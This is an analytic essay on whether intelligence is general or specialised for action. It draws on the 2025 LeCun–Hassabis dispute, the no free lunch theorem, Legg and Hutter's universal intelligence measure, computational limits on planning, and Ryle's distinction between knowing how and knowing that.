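# Is intelligence general, or is it specialised competence for action?

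## The question and the terms in which it is argued

Intelligence is the capacity, in people, animals and machines, to learn, solve problems and act sensibly. Researchers disagree about whether it is one general capacity, useful for almost anything, or a collection of competences, each suited to particular tasks. Psychologists faced this question with Alfred Binet's test of 1905. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes the test as 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, that ranked each child against others of the same age. Its users had to wonder whether one ranking could represent so many abilities. Computer scientists faced the question in the 1950s, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. It treated every problem as a search through possible solutions with a check at the end. *Learning Abstractions*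 (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) explains that the search was usually hopeless because the number of possibilities grows too fast for most interesting problems.

Today the argument is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for a machine with at least the range of human abilities. Whether the name makes sense depends partly on whether human abilities are themselves general. Two leading AI researchers publicly disagreed about this in December 2025.

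### The exchange of December 2025

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was leaving Meta to start a company when he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, even in people (The Information Bottleneck, *EP20*, 15 December 2025). According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argues that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to us. His favourite example is chess, where finding a good move requires searching a huge tree of continuations, and human brains lack the speed and memory for that. He had already called "AGI" a misnomer in a talk in Paris in February 2025, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He told James Manyika, a Google executive, that anyone can buy a $30 gadget that will beat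 them at chess.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he holds that human brains, and the large neural networks behind current AI products, are approximate Turing machines, and so could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation any computer can. Hassabis also used the chess example to support his own view. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest human player, plays imperfectly because his memory and his time for each move are limited. Hassabis was impressed that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering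 invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, February 2026) gave a fuller reply from LeCun's side, denying that people are general even in Hassabis's sense. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, but mainly argue that it wouldn't matter if it were. They say that a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a small fraction of the problems that exist, and that people overlook this because they cannot see their own blind spots. They are also blunter about chess than LeCun had been, arguing that Carlsen is good only compared with other humans. They consider him bad at chess by any standard that leaves humans out, because it is now easy to write a program that plays far better.

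Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument about the Turing machine, and they could have taken it further. A laptop also approximates a Turing machine, since it can run any program that fits in its memory, but nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. Learning means finding, from experience, the program that a task needs, and a machine that can run every program may be very bad at finding any of them.

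The chess example is weaker than LeCun and his co-authors suggest. A decathlete who loses the 100 metres to a sprinter is still a generalist. Carlsen's defeats show that, even at its limit, human learning falls well short of the best possible performance in some domains, but they don't show how many other things he could learn.

Hassabis's point about invention is harder to dismiss, but it needs two qualifications. First, a list of human achievements can only contain things that humans can do, and Goldfeder and colleagues complain with some justification that people define generality by human abilities and then admire humans for having it. Second, no single person designed the 747. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that the unit of human intelligence is the "collective brain", which accumulates knowledge over generations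 because people copy one another so faithfully. Still, other primates have produced nothing comparable, and humans did not evolve under selection for calculus. People do calculus badly compared with computers, but their ability to do it at all still needs explaining.

The two men agree on more than their tone suggests. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both, in separate remarks, had said large language models (neural networks trained to predict text) are not a path to human-level intelligence. LeCun told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will some day match people in every domain, and that his objection is to the word "general".

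### Four senses of "general"

The word covers at least four properties in this argument, and a system can have some of them without the others.

Universality is competence at every possible task, or at every task that a computer could in principle perform. Legg and Hutter's formal measure of machine intelligence has this scope, since it scores an agent across all computable environments. No one in the dispute believes that a person or any other finite system has universal competence, and both sides cite the no free lunch theorem, a result about the limits of learning algorithms, in support. Hassabis's Turing-machine argument concerns a weaker form of universality, which covers everything computable given enough time.

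Breadth is competence at many different kinds of task, though not at all of them. People have it, but a pocket calculator does not, even though its arithmetic is superhuman. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* takes both examples from a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen and colleagues. Hassabis defines AGI as a system able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do, which is a definition of breadth. So when LeCun attacked the idea, Hassabis was defending a claim about breadth, but he used an argument about universality. His claim didn't need that argument, which was the easiest part of his case for opponents to attack.

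Adaptability is the capacity to acquire competence at new tasks, measured by how quickly a learner does so and from how little experience. The best-known definition of this kind, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, is from the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with allowance for priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system knew at the start, experience is the practice it had, and generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far the test tasks depart from that practice. The allowances matter because a programmer can give a system skill at a single task through built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of training data. Similarly, two students who earn the same mark in Spanish after a year are not equally quick learners if one grew up speaking Italian.

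"General" can also describe a mechanism inside a system. A domain-general mechanism serves many kinds of task, and a domain-specific one serves a single kind. A system can handle many kinds of task without a domain-general mechanism, just as a large hospital treats nearly every illness by sending patients to departments that know little of one another's work. A system produced by a domain-general mechanism can still be narrow. DeepMind's AlphaZero applied one learning method to chess, shogi and Go, but its engineers trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play Go.

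Goldfeder and colleagues sort existing definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a system must be able to do tasks straight away or must be able to learn them. The second is whether those tasks include everything, everything important, everything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. Their own goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills.

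This is adaptability with a very wide scope. The paper describes Chollet's definition as the nearest to its own. It objects that he would benchmark progress against human intelligence, and that he uses the label "general" while admitting that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", which it considers a contradiction in terms. Dropping the label would remove the contradiction.

To that extent the dispute is verbal. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the name of a field's goal affects what people build: a researcher who believes that humans are general may settle for imitating them. That is a decent reason to choose words carefully, but it is not evidence about intelligence. They acknowledge that their own goal leaves "utility" undefined. They also reject definitions based on performance because nobody can test a system on an ever-growing list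 of tasks, but measuring how fast a system learns also requires choosing a list of things for it to learn.

The factual part of the dispute is mostly about how much performance a system loses by covering many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues think a system that covers many unlike tasks gives up performance on each, so an adaptable learner should produce specialists, one to fold proteins and another to fold laundry. If unlike tasks share much underlying structure, practice at one is partly practice at the others, and one system might do both jobs well without needing many more resources. How far human learning reaches beyond the tasks that evolution rewarded is also a factual question. People could agree on every definition above and still disagree about both questions.

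### Being specialised and being for action

LeCun also claims that intelligence is for action, a point often obscured by the argument over the word "general". In his view, intelligence consists of predicting the consequences of possible actions and using those predictions to plan. The predictions would come from a world model, which takes the present state of the world and a possible action and returns the state that would follow. An agent with such a model can set a goal and work out a sequence of actions to reach it, even in a situation that is new to it.

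A person can accept that intelligence is specialised and deny that it is for action, or the reverse. The two claims look like one idea because a single evolutionary argument seems to support both. On this argument, brains evolved to keep animals alive, so they must be good at a limited set of things, and those things must be actions.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition is about action, and it is also very general. They wanted a measure that would apply to humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They noted that an experimenter cannot explain a goal to a dog and has to guide it with food, so they based their measure for machines on reward too. They accepted the drawback that an agent may score badly either because it failed at the task or because it never worked out what the task was. LeCun also defines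 intelligence in terms of action, but he denies that any intelligence is general.

One can also favour breadth and be indifferent to action. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar for AGI at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and Hassabis also speaks of cognitive tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues object that his wording seems to leave out physical tasks such as locomotion. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the clearest case of specialisation without action, though Goldfeder and colleagues use it to promote specialisation. It does its one job superbly, but it pursues no goal in any environment and takes no actions whose consequences it could predict.

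LeCun himself sometimes loosens the tie between intelligence and action. He tells Manyika that astronomers predict the planets very well even though they cannot intervene on them. He requires any intelligent system to have a representation that permits predictions, "and possibly predictions conditioned on actions", so predicting the effects of actions seems to be optional. The claim that intelligence evolved to guide action also differs from the claim that guiding action is what intelligence is. A capacity that arose for one purpose can be used for others, as Hassabis's example of hunter-gatherers and chess suggests.

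### A chess engine, a cat, a champion and a language model

Four familiar cases can be placed on both scales. For the action scale, a graded measure is more useful than a yes or no. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) offers five dimensions along which a system can be more or less of an agent: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time.

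A chess engine is an extreme case of specialisation. It scores higher on action than most people would guess, because it has a goal, considers possible moves and the positions that would follow, and picks the move that leads towards a win. This process follows LeCun's recipe of state, action and next state. The engine scores poorly on Lassiter and Bent's other dimensions, since its environment is a board and an ordinary engine learns nothing from one game to the next.

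A cat is highly competent at action by any definition. It perceives, moves, pursues its own goals and remembers where the food is. LeCun puts animals like it well ahead of current AI in understanding the physical world and in planning. This is an instance of what roboticists call Moravec's paradox, that skills which come easily to animals are hard for machines. Most people would call a cat specialised, and its range of abilities is modest compared with a human's, but it can also adapt. Legg and Hutter mention a cat that learnt to hide as soon as it heard the word "vet", which evolution had not prepared it to recognise.

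Whether the chess champion counts as general or specialised depends on whether one is judging the skill or the person. The skill is about as narrow as human skills get, but the person who has it also talks, cooks, crosses roads and could probably learn bookkeeping. LeCun's side looks at the skill, finds that a cheap program beats it, and infers that humans are specialised, while Hassabis looks at the person. The champion is an agent on all five of Lassiter and Bent's dimensions, though much of chess, such as reviewing a finished game for mistakes, involves no action beyond thinking.

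A large language model has great breadth, at least in text. It can discuss contract law, debug code and suggest a recipe. It can also adapt to a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, but Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that the ability to learn from experience is still missing, The Decoder reported. Its place on the action scale depends on how people set it up. A bare model continues a text, and LeCun objects that it does so without searching for the output that best meets a goal. With tools and a task to finish, the same model fits OpenAI's definition of an agent, quoted by Lassiter and Bent, as a system that independently accomplishes tasks for its user. The network's weights can be identical in both cases, so it is awkward to treat action-orientation as a property of the intelligence alone.

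In these four cases, greater breadth does not consistently come with more action, and the ranking by breadth may differ from the ranking by adaptability. The cat has far less breadth than the language model, but it keeps learning from what happens to it.

### What different kinds of evidence could show

A mathematical proof can establish whether any learner could succeed at every task, and what a learner must assume to succeed at any task at all. But the proof holds only for the set of tasks defined in its premises, and the tasks that people and machines meet may not be typical of that set. Philosophical argument, helped by some formal results about agents, bears on whether intelligence consists in acting or only originated in it.

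Correlation studies address breadth by checking whether the people, animals or AI models that do well on one test also do well on very different ones. If they do, something connects the abilities, but researchers cannot tell from the correlations alone whether it is one mechanism, many small overlapping ones, or good schooling. Training experiments get closer to causes, because the experimenter teaches one task and then tests another. If nothing carries over, the tasks may have nothing in common, or the training may have been poor.

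Studies of judgement can show whether a simple rule suited to one situation works better there than a general-purpose method, and how much worse the rule does when the situation changes. Experiments on seeing, moving and handling things test whether physical skills need separate knowledge that someone could lack and still reason perfectly well.

None of this is direct evidence about mechanism. To get that, researchers have to examine whether different tasks use the same parts of a brain or network, and even a shared part may do quite different jobs at different times. Comparisons of generalist and specialist AI systems come closest to measuring the extra resources that breadth requires. They are fair only to the extent that the two sides have similar data, computing power and money. If a generalist wins with a hundred times the budget, we can't conclude that breadth requires few extra resources.

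## Whether a general learner is possible: the mathematical arguments

Learning from examples means generalising to cases the learner has not seen. The no free lunch theorem limits how well any method can do this without assumptions about the world. David Wolpert published it in 1996, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, and people who doubt that intelligence can be general have used it in their arguments ever since. A small case that is easy to check by hand shows where the limit comes from.

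### A case with three inputs

Three mushrooms, A, B and C, are each either edible or not, so there are eight ways to label them. In mathematical terms, each way is a function. A learner sees the true labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. Whatever labels it sees, exactly two of the eight functions fit them, and those two disagree about C, so either guess is right under one and wrong under the other. There are four possible pairs of labels for A and B, so any learner is right under four of the eight functions. If all eight are equally likely, every learner has a 50% chance of guessing C correctly.

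For example, two learners, a repeater and a contrarian, guess the label of C from the labels of A and B. When A and B have the same label, the repeater guesses that C has it too, and the contrarian guesses the opposite label. When A and B differ, both guess yes.

| Labels of A, B, C | Repeater's guess about C | Contrarian's guess about C | Equal weights | Weights favouring simple functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
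| yes, yes, yes | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| yes, no, yes | right | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| yes, no, no | wrong | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, yes, yes | right | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, yes, no | wrong | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no, no, no | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |

With equal weights, each learner scores 4/8. The last column describes a world where the two simplest functions, which give every mushroom the same label, are more likely than the others. There the repeater scores 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4, or 2/3, and the contrarian scores 1/3. The learners haven't changed, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from the new weights.

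Wolpert's theorem extends the 50% result to any finite number of inputs, if we count only unseen cases, mark each guess either right or wrong, and average equally over all functions. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes someone who tries to predict, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 128 possible prediction rules and eight possible histories, and every rule has the same spread of results. It makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

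The result has an odd consequence for cross-validation, a common way to choose between learning methods. Researchers hold back part of the data and keep the method that predicts that part best. Averaged equally over all functions, keeping the method that predicts it worst does just as well on unseen cases.

### What the equal weights assume

An equal weighting amounts to believing that a separate coin toss settled the label of every unseen case. A learner can then infer nothing about those cases from the ones it has seen. Even after a million edible mushrooms, the next has only a fifty percent chance of being edible. All learners therefore do equally badly. Critics of the theorem, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite with approval, concluded that it describes a universe where learning is impossible.

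Wolpert (2020) replies in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that he uses the equal weighting as a tool and never recommended it as a description of the world. His main point is that a learner's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. In the table, likewise, a learner's score is the sum, over all functions, of the function's weight times the learner's success on it. Unequal weights do not by themselves favour any particular learner, since the contrarian would win if "yes, yes, no" and "no, no, yes" had more weight than the other functions.

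Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that much, but they reject Wolpert's further claim that the user of an algorithm must show that the real weights suit it. They think the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that all algorithms are equivalent, because that claim needs a reason for the equal weighting, and they find none in Wolpert's work. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of objective probabilities for whole learning situations.

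They do defend a weaker statement that needs no weighting. Any algorithm that maps data to conclusions does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In the mushroom case, if the learner gets a function wrong, a rival that always names that function will succeed. So every learner needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that lead it to prefer some explanations of its data to others, and every such bias is wrong in some situation.

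This rules out universality, which neither LeCun nor Hassabis attributes to people. It does not rule out broad competence, because a broadly competent learner can still fail on a vast number of functions that nobody ever meets. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post that is otherwise sceptical about generality, calls the theorems "uninteresting" for this reason.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model (a set of hypotheses to choose from). The algorithm stays the same whether the data concern mushrooms or mortgages, but the user supplies different hypotheses each time. Such a method is domain-general, although each use relies on domain-specific assumptions. Whether this counts as a general learner depends on whether the learner is taken to include the person who chooses the hypotheses.

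### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the price of generality

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, two years before he published his definition of intelligence, François Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that the no free lunch theorem lets us "know this for a fact". In his view, humans are specialised in the problem of being human, just as octopuses are specialised in the problem of being octopuses. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem similarly in 2026 to dismiss any definition of AGI that requires true generality. They cite Wolpert and Macready's version for search problems, from *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), under which better performance on one class of problems is always offset by worse performance on another.

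Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepted the theorem but denied that it matters in a universe as regular as ours. His argument relies on a sequence of rules for predicting coin flips, each more general than the last.

The narrowest rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. It is ideal for a coin with that bias, but it can't learn the bias of any other coin. Laplace's rule of succession initially treats every possible bias as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next head a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so the probability begins at 1/2 and moves towards the observed frequency of heads.

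We can calculate how much worse this flexibility makes the predictions. A common way to score a rule that predicts probabilities is to add log₂(1/p) bits whenever something happens to which the rule gave probability p, so a lower score is better. An outcome with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and an outcome with probability 1/4 adds two. Suppose that 1,000 flips produce 730 heads. The 73% rule adds about 0.454 bits for each head and 1.889 for each tail, or about 841 bits in all. Laplace's rule gives the whole sequence a probability of 730! × 270!/1001!, whatever the order of the flips, so its score is about 846 bits. The difference is about 4.8 bits, or 0.6% of the total, and it grows very slowly. After a million flips it is still under ten bits.

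The same calculation for other coins gives these totals, in bits per 1,000 flips.

| Rule | 730 heads | 500 heads | 70 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73% heads | 841 | 1,172 | 1,789 |
| Laplace's rule | 846 | 1,005 | 372 |
| Always 50% heads | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The specialist rule saves five bits on the coin it fits but loses more than 1,400 on a coin that comes up heads 7% of the time.

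Laplace's rule also fails to detect some patterns. If the coin repeats heads, tails, tails forever, the rule's probability for heads settles at 1/3, and its average loss stays at about 0.92 bits per flip. A person soon notices the pattern and predicts almost perfectly. Solomonoff induction, at the far end of Yudkowsky's ordering, is an idealised method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. It would eventually learn to predict any pattern that a compact program can generate.

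Part of this ordering has a formal counterpart. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that the philosopher Gordon Belot studied several types of computable prediction rule and showed that, for any such rule, another does well everywhere the first does and in some other situations too. So one learner can be strictly more general than another, even though no learner is the most general.

Yudkowsky's argument is a good answer to Chollet's use of the theorem, but it considers only how much data generality requires, not how much computation. Laplace's rule needs two counters and some division, whereas Solomonoff induction needs more computation than any computer could perform. Yudkowsky himself calls it "utterly intractable". Somewhere between the two, the computing time required must become a serious problem.

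He also concedes that starting with the right answer helps a learner more when the first few flips matter a great deal. Animals are often in that position. A foal that has to stand within hours of birth doesn't have time for hundreds of experiments with its legs, so natural selection would favour foals that are born knowing how to stand.

A learner can start with a built-in answer and still revise it. Chollet had suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not even learn to use the limbs. Yudkowsky thought the part of the brain that controls movement might be as rigid as the 73% rule, which never changes its estimate, or might work like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. That version of Laplace's rule also begins at 73%, but if the coin really gives 7% heads, its estimate falls to 13% after 1,000 flips and to below 8% after 10,000. An argument that human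 intelligence is specialised therefore has to show how hard our innate expectations are to revise, not just that we have them.

### Simple data and simple learners

In his reply, Yudkowsky assumes that real problems have regularities that one learner can exploit in many domains. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption with neural networks.

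Goldblum and colleagues measure regularity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Strings with short descriptions are rare, since at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, and each further bit halves that limit. Weighting all possible datasets equally therefore amounts to expecting data without regularities, and Goldblum and colleagues prove a version of the no free lunch theorem directly from the rarity of short descriptions.

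Real data are usually much easier to compress than random data. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks to predict the labels in various datasets, then used the networks to compress those labels. Most of the compressed versions, including the network and the decompression code, were far shorter than a plain list of the labels, which would be almost impossible if the labels were random.

Goldblum and colleagues tested convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. These networks have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. The researchers turned each column of a table into a pixel, so the positions of the pixels had no meaning. The networks still predicted well on rows they had not seen. A mathematical bound accounted for most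 of that success. The shorter the description of a trained network, the more tightly the bound limits its extra error on new data. The bias for images was useless here, but the networks also had a more general bias towards simple solutions, which was enough for them to predict well.

Language models have a similar bias towards simplicity. The researchers generated number sequences from small formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to more complex sequences, and the bias was stronger in its larger versions. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from human text, so the researchers also had untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random weights, generate strings of zeros and ones. These also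 produced simple strings far more often than complex ones.

The untrained models mostly preferred repetition, which is a modest sort of simplicity. The experiment with tables shows only that an image network has some ability outside its own field, not that it matches the best method designed for tables. The datasets are also a selected sample, because people collect and publish data when they expect something in it to be predictable. This matters little for breadth, since a broad system has to do the tasks people care about, but it would be a serious problem for an argument that the universe as a whole is simple.

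Goldblum and colleagues also argue that a single learner could, in principle, include the choice of method that a human expert makes for each problem. They calculate that a program could choose among 100 million candidate models by cross-validation on 20,000 examples, and that the chosen model's error on new data would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. Training 100 million models would still be expensive. They also do not think that present architectures are universal. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a bounded amount of computation on each input and fail on some problems that have short solutions.

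It is disputed whether the preference for simplicity can be justified without appealing to experience. Lattimore and Hutter, in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), argue that a universal bias towards simplicity would let one algorithm succeed in every interesting domain. Wolpert answers that they have assumed a weighting under which their algorithm does well. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that the no-free-lunch theorems would make general learning futile, which contradicts our experience, but it admits that trusting induction because it has worked so far is circular.

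Wolpert is right about the logic, and his argument is the problem of induction, usually credited to David Hume. But the problem gives specialised systems no advantage over general ones. A protein-folding program relies on new proteins folding like known ones, and nobody can prove that without assumptions either.

### A score for universal intelligence

The most ambitious use of simplicity is the formula with which Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence into a score:

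$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here Υ (capital upsilon) is the agent's score, and π is its policy, the rule that gives its action in each situation. E is the set of all computable environments, and μ is one of them. A very simple environment would be a game in which the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a reward when it is right. V is the expected total reward from following π in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1, so that no single environment can dominate the sum. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight. An environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes twenty bits has a weight of about a millionth.

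Legg and Hutter wanted their formula to capture the difference between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated him at chess. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Under the formula, Deep Blue earns reward in a few environments and little anywhere else.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the measure because no finite system could perform strongly across all computable environments, and because it rewards ability instead of adaptability. The first objection would count against making such performance a goal, but a scale can rank systems even if none can reach the top. The second is weaker still, because an agent in this framework has to learn how each environment works while it collects reward, so quick learners will tend to score higher.

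The weights are a more serious problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as a reason for weighting the environments this way. Nobody can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

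The length of a program also depends on its language, which is set by the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. This choice makes fairly little difference to Kolmogorov complexity, because switching machines changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. But the formula uses the length as an exponent, so a shift of twenty bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

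Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Hutter had earlier defined an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers all computable environments, weights them by simplicity, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. By construction, AIXI has the maximum score on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter proved that its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum on a different machine, and that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. They called the rankings produced by the measure, which Hutter had co-proposed, "entirely subjective".

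The proof uses a "dogmatic prior". For any policy, such as sitting still, there is a reference machine on which a very short program produces an environment that behaves normally while the agent sits still but gives zero reward for ever once it does anything else. Because the program is so short, the agent's prior gives this environment a large weight. The agent therefore sits still as long as it expects some reward from doing so, and never finds out that moving was safe.

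Pure prediction doesn't have this problem to the same degree. A forecaster with a strange prior sees what happens whatever it predicts, and it makes a bounded number of mistakes on any computable sequence. An agent sees only the results of its own actions, so a bad assumption can keep it from taking the actions that would reveal the error. Generality is therefore harder to secure for action than for prediction, which is a problem for anyone who defines intelligence as both general and directed at action. Extra exploration helps, and Leike and Hutter mention agents that do it. Their reference machines are also contrived, as they admit about one of them, but no one has found a natural reference machine that would settle the ranking.

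They also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another. This makes an earlier theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal less impressive. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already said that you would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. An agent that starts out knowing a lot about Earth will do better here, however it does in other environments.

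### Finite resources and hard planning problems

The best argument for the specialist view is that real systems have limited memory and time. This argument doesn't depend on the theorem, which holds however much of either a learner has. Goldfeder and colleagues make the argument about energy, reasoning that if a system spreads a finite amount over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero.

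The arithmetic is correct for tasks with nothing in common, but Laplace's rule is a counterexample to the general claim. The rule works for every possible bias of a coin, an infinite number of tasks, with only two counters. It doesn't divide its energy among these tasks because it uses the same procedure for every bias.

A learner with finite memory can't store most functions. An arbitrary labelling of every combination of forty yes-or-no features, for example, takes about a trillion bits. But a specialist can't learn such a labelling from a few examples either, and can only memorise it. General learners and specialists compete on tasks with some structure, and which does better depends on how much of that structure the tasks share.

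*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* considers what would follow if different kinds of intelligence had little in common. The post imagines scoring social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100 and multiplying the three scores to measure a system's power. If the same effort could produce (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) or (100, 5, 5), the products would be 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised system would be the most powerful. The post makes clear that these numbers are invented, and they don't follow from any theorem. A commenter challenged the model by pointing out that people became chemical engineers and programmers before evolution had produced any animal specialised in either.

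Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from the theory of computation. Much of what people mean by "being able to do anything" is planning, and they cite a 1994 analysis by Tom Bylander to show that planning is intractable in the worst case even in a very simple setting called STRIPS, where the state of the world is a list of facts, each true or false, and every action has preconditions and changes some of the facts. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Forty facts allow about a trillion states, and some goals can be reached only by enormously long plans. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving 64 discs requires about 18 quintillion moves.

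A worst-case result concerns the hardest problems of a given size and does not show how often they come up. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is also notoriously hard in the worst case, but Wolpert presumes that years of research have produced algorithms suited to the instances researchers care about. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that planning is often feasible in practice. They attribute this to specialisation, arguing that an agent that limits its environments and goals can exploit their structure and avoid the worst cases.

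Narrowing a task sometimes makes it tractable, but not always. Even a machine designed only for the Tower of Hanoi would need about 18 quintillion moves to solve the 64-disc version. Finding the method is much easier. Within an hour, many people work out a short one that works for any number of discs: move the smaller discs aside, move the largest, and then put the smaller ones back on top of it, handling the smaller stack in the same way.

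## Whether intelligence lies in acting or in modelling the world

Someone who has read the method for the Tower of Hanoi may still get lost after ten moves, while a child who has played with the discs for a week may solve the puzzle without being able to explain how. Philosophers call the reader's knowledge "knowing that" and the child's "knowing how". If acting well always required consulting some knowledge first, intelligence would lie in that knowledge, and the action would only apply it.

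### Ryle's regress

The best-known attack on that picture is Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society. Ryle argued against the doctrine that an action is clever only because a separate act of thinking accompanies and steers it. According to that doctrine, a good cook first considers a rule about omelettes and then obeys it.

Ryle points out that people can also consider a rule cleverly or stupidly. They may pick the wrong rule, or the right rule at the wrong moment. If every clever act needed an earlier clever act of considering a rule, that earlier act would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin. He compares this to a world where no one can borrow money because no one has any.

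He also imagines a strong chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because the right maxim doesn't occur to him when he needs it, or he can't see how it applies. Another maxim about when to use the others would leave him with the same difficulty. Similarly, a pupil may not see that a conclusion follows from its premises. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as one more fact but still doesn't draw the conclusion.

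In Ryle's view, "cleverly" describes how a person does something and does not refer to a second, hidden activity, just as "tidy" describes how the things in a room are arranged.

Ryle locates intelligence in performance, and he counts reasoning as something people do. A mathematician at her desk exercises know-how as directly as a footballer does. His argument therefore does not clearly support the claim that intelligence is for action, because the performance need not have any effect outside the performer's head.

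### The reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that

In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) deny that knowing how and knowing that are fundamentally different kinds of knowledge. In a simple version of their theory, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim.

To see where they part from Ryle, it helps to have his argument in steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a reconstruction with three premises:

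1. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
3. Anyone who uses their knowledge of a proposition has to contemplate the proposition.

Contemplating is also something people do, so by the first premise it requires knowing how to contemplate, and the steps repeat forever. Ryle concludes that the second premise is false.

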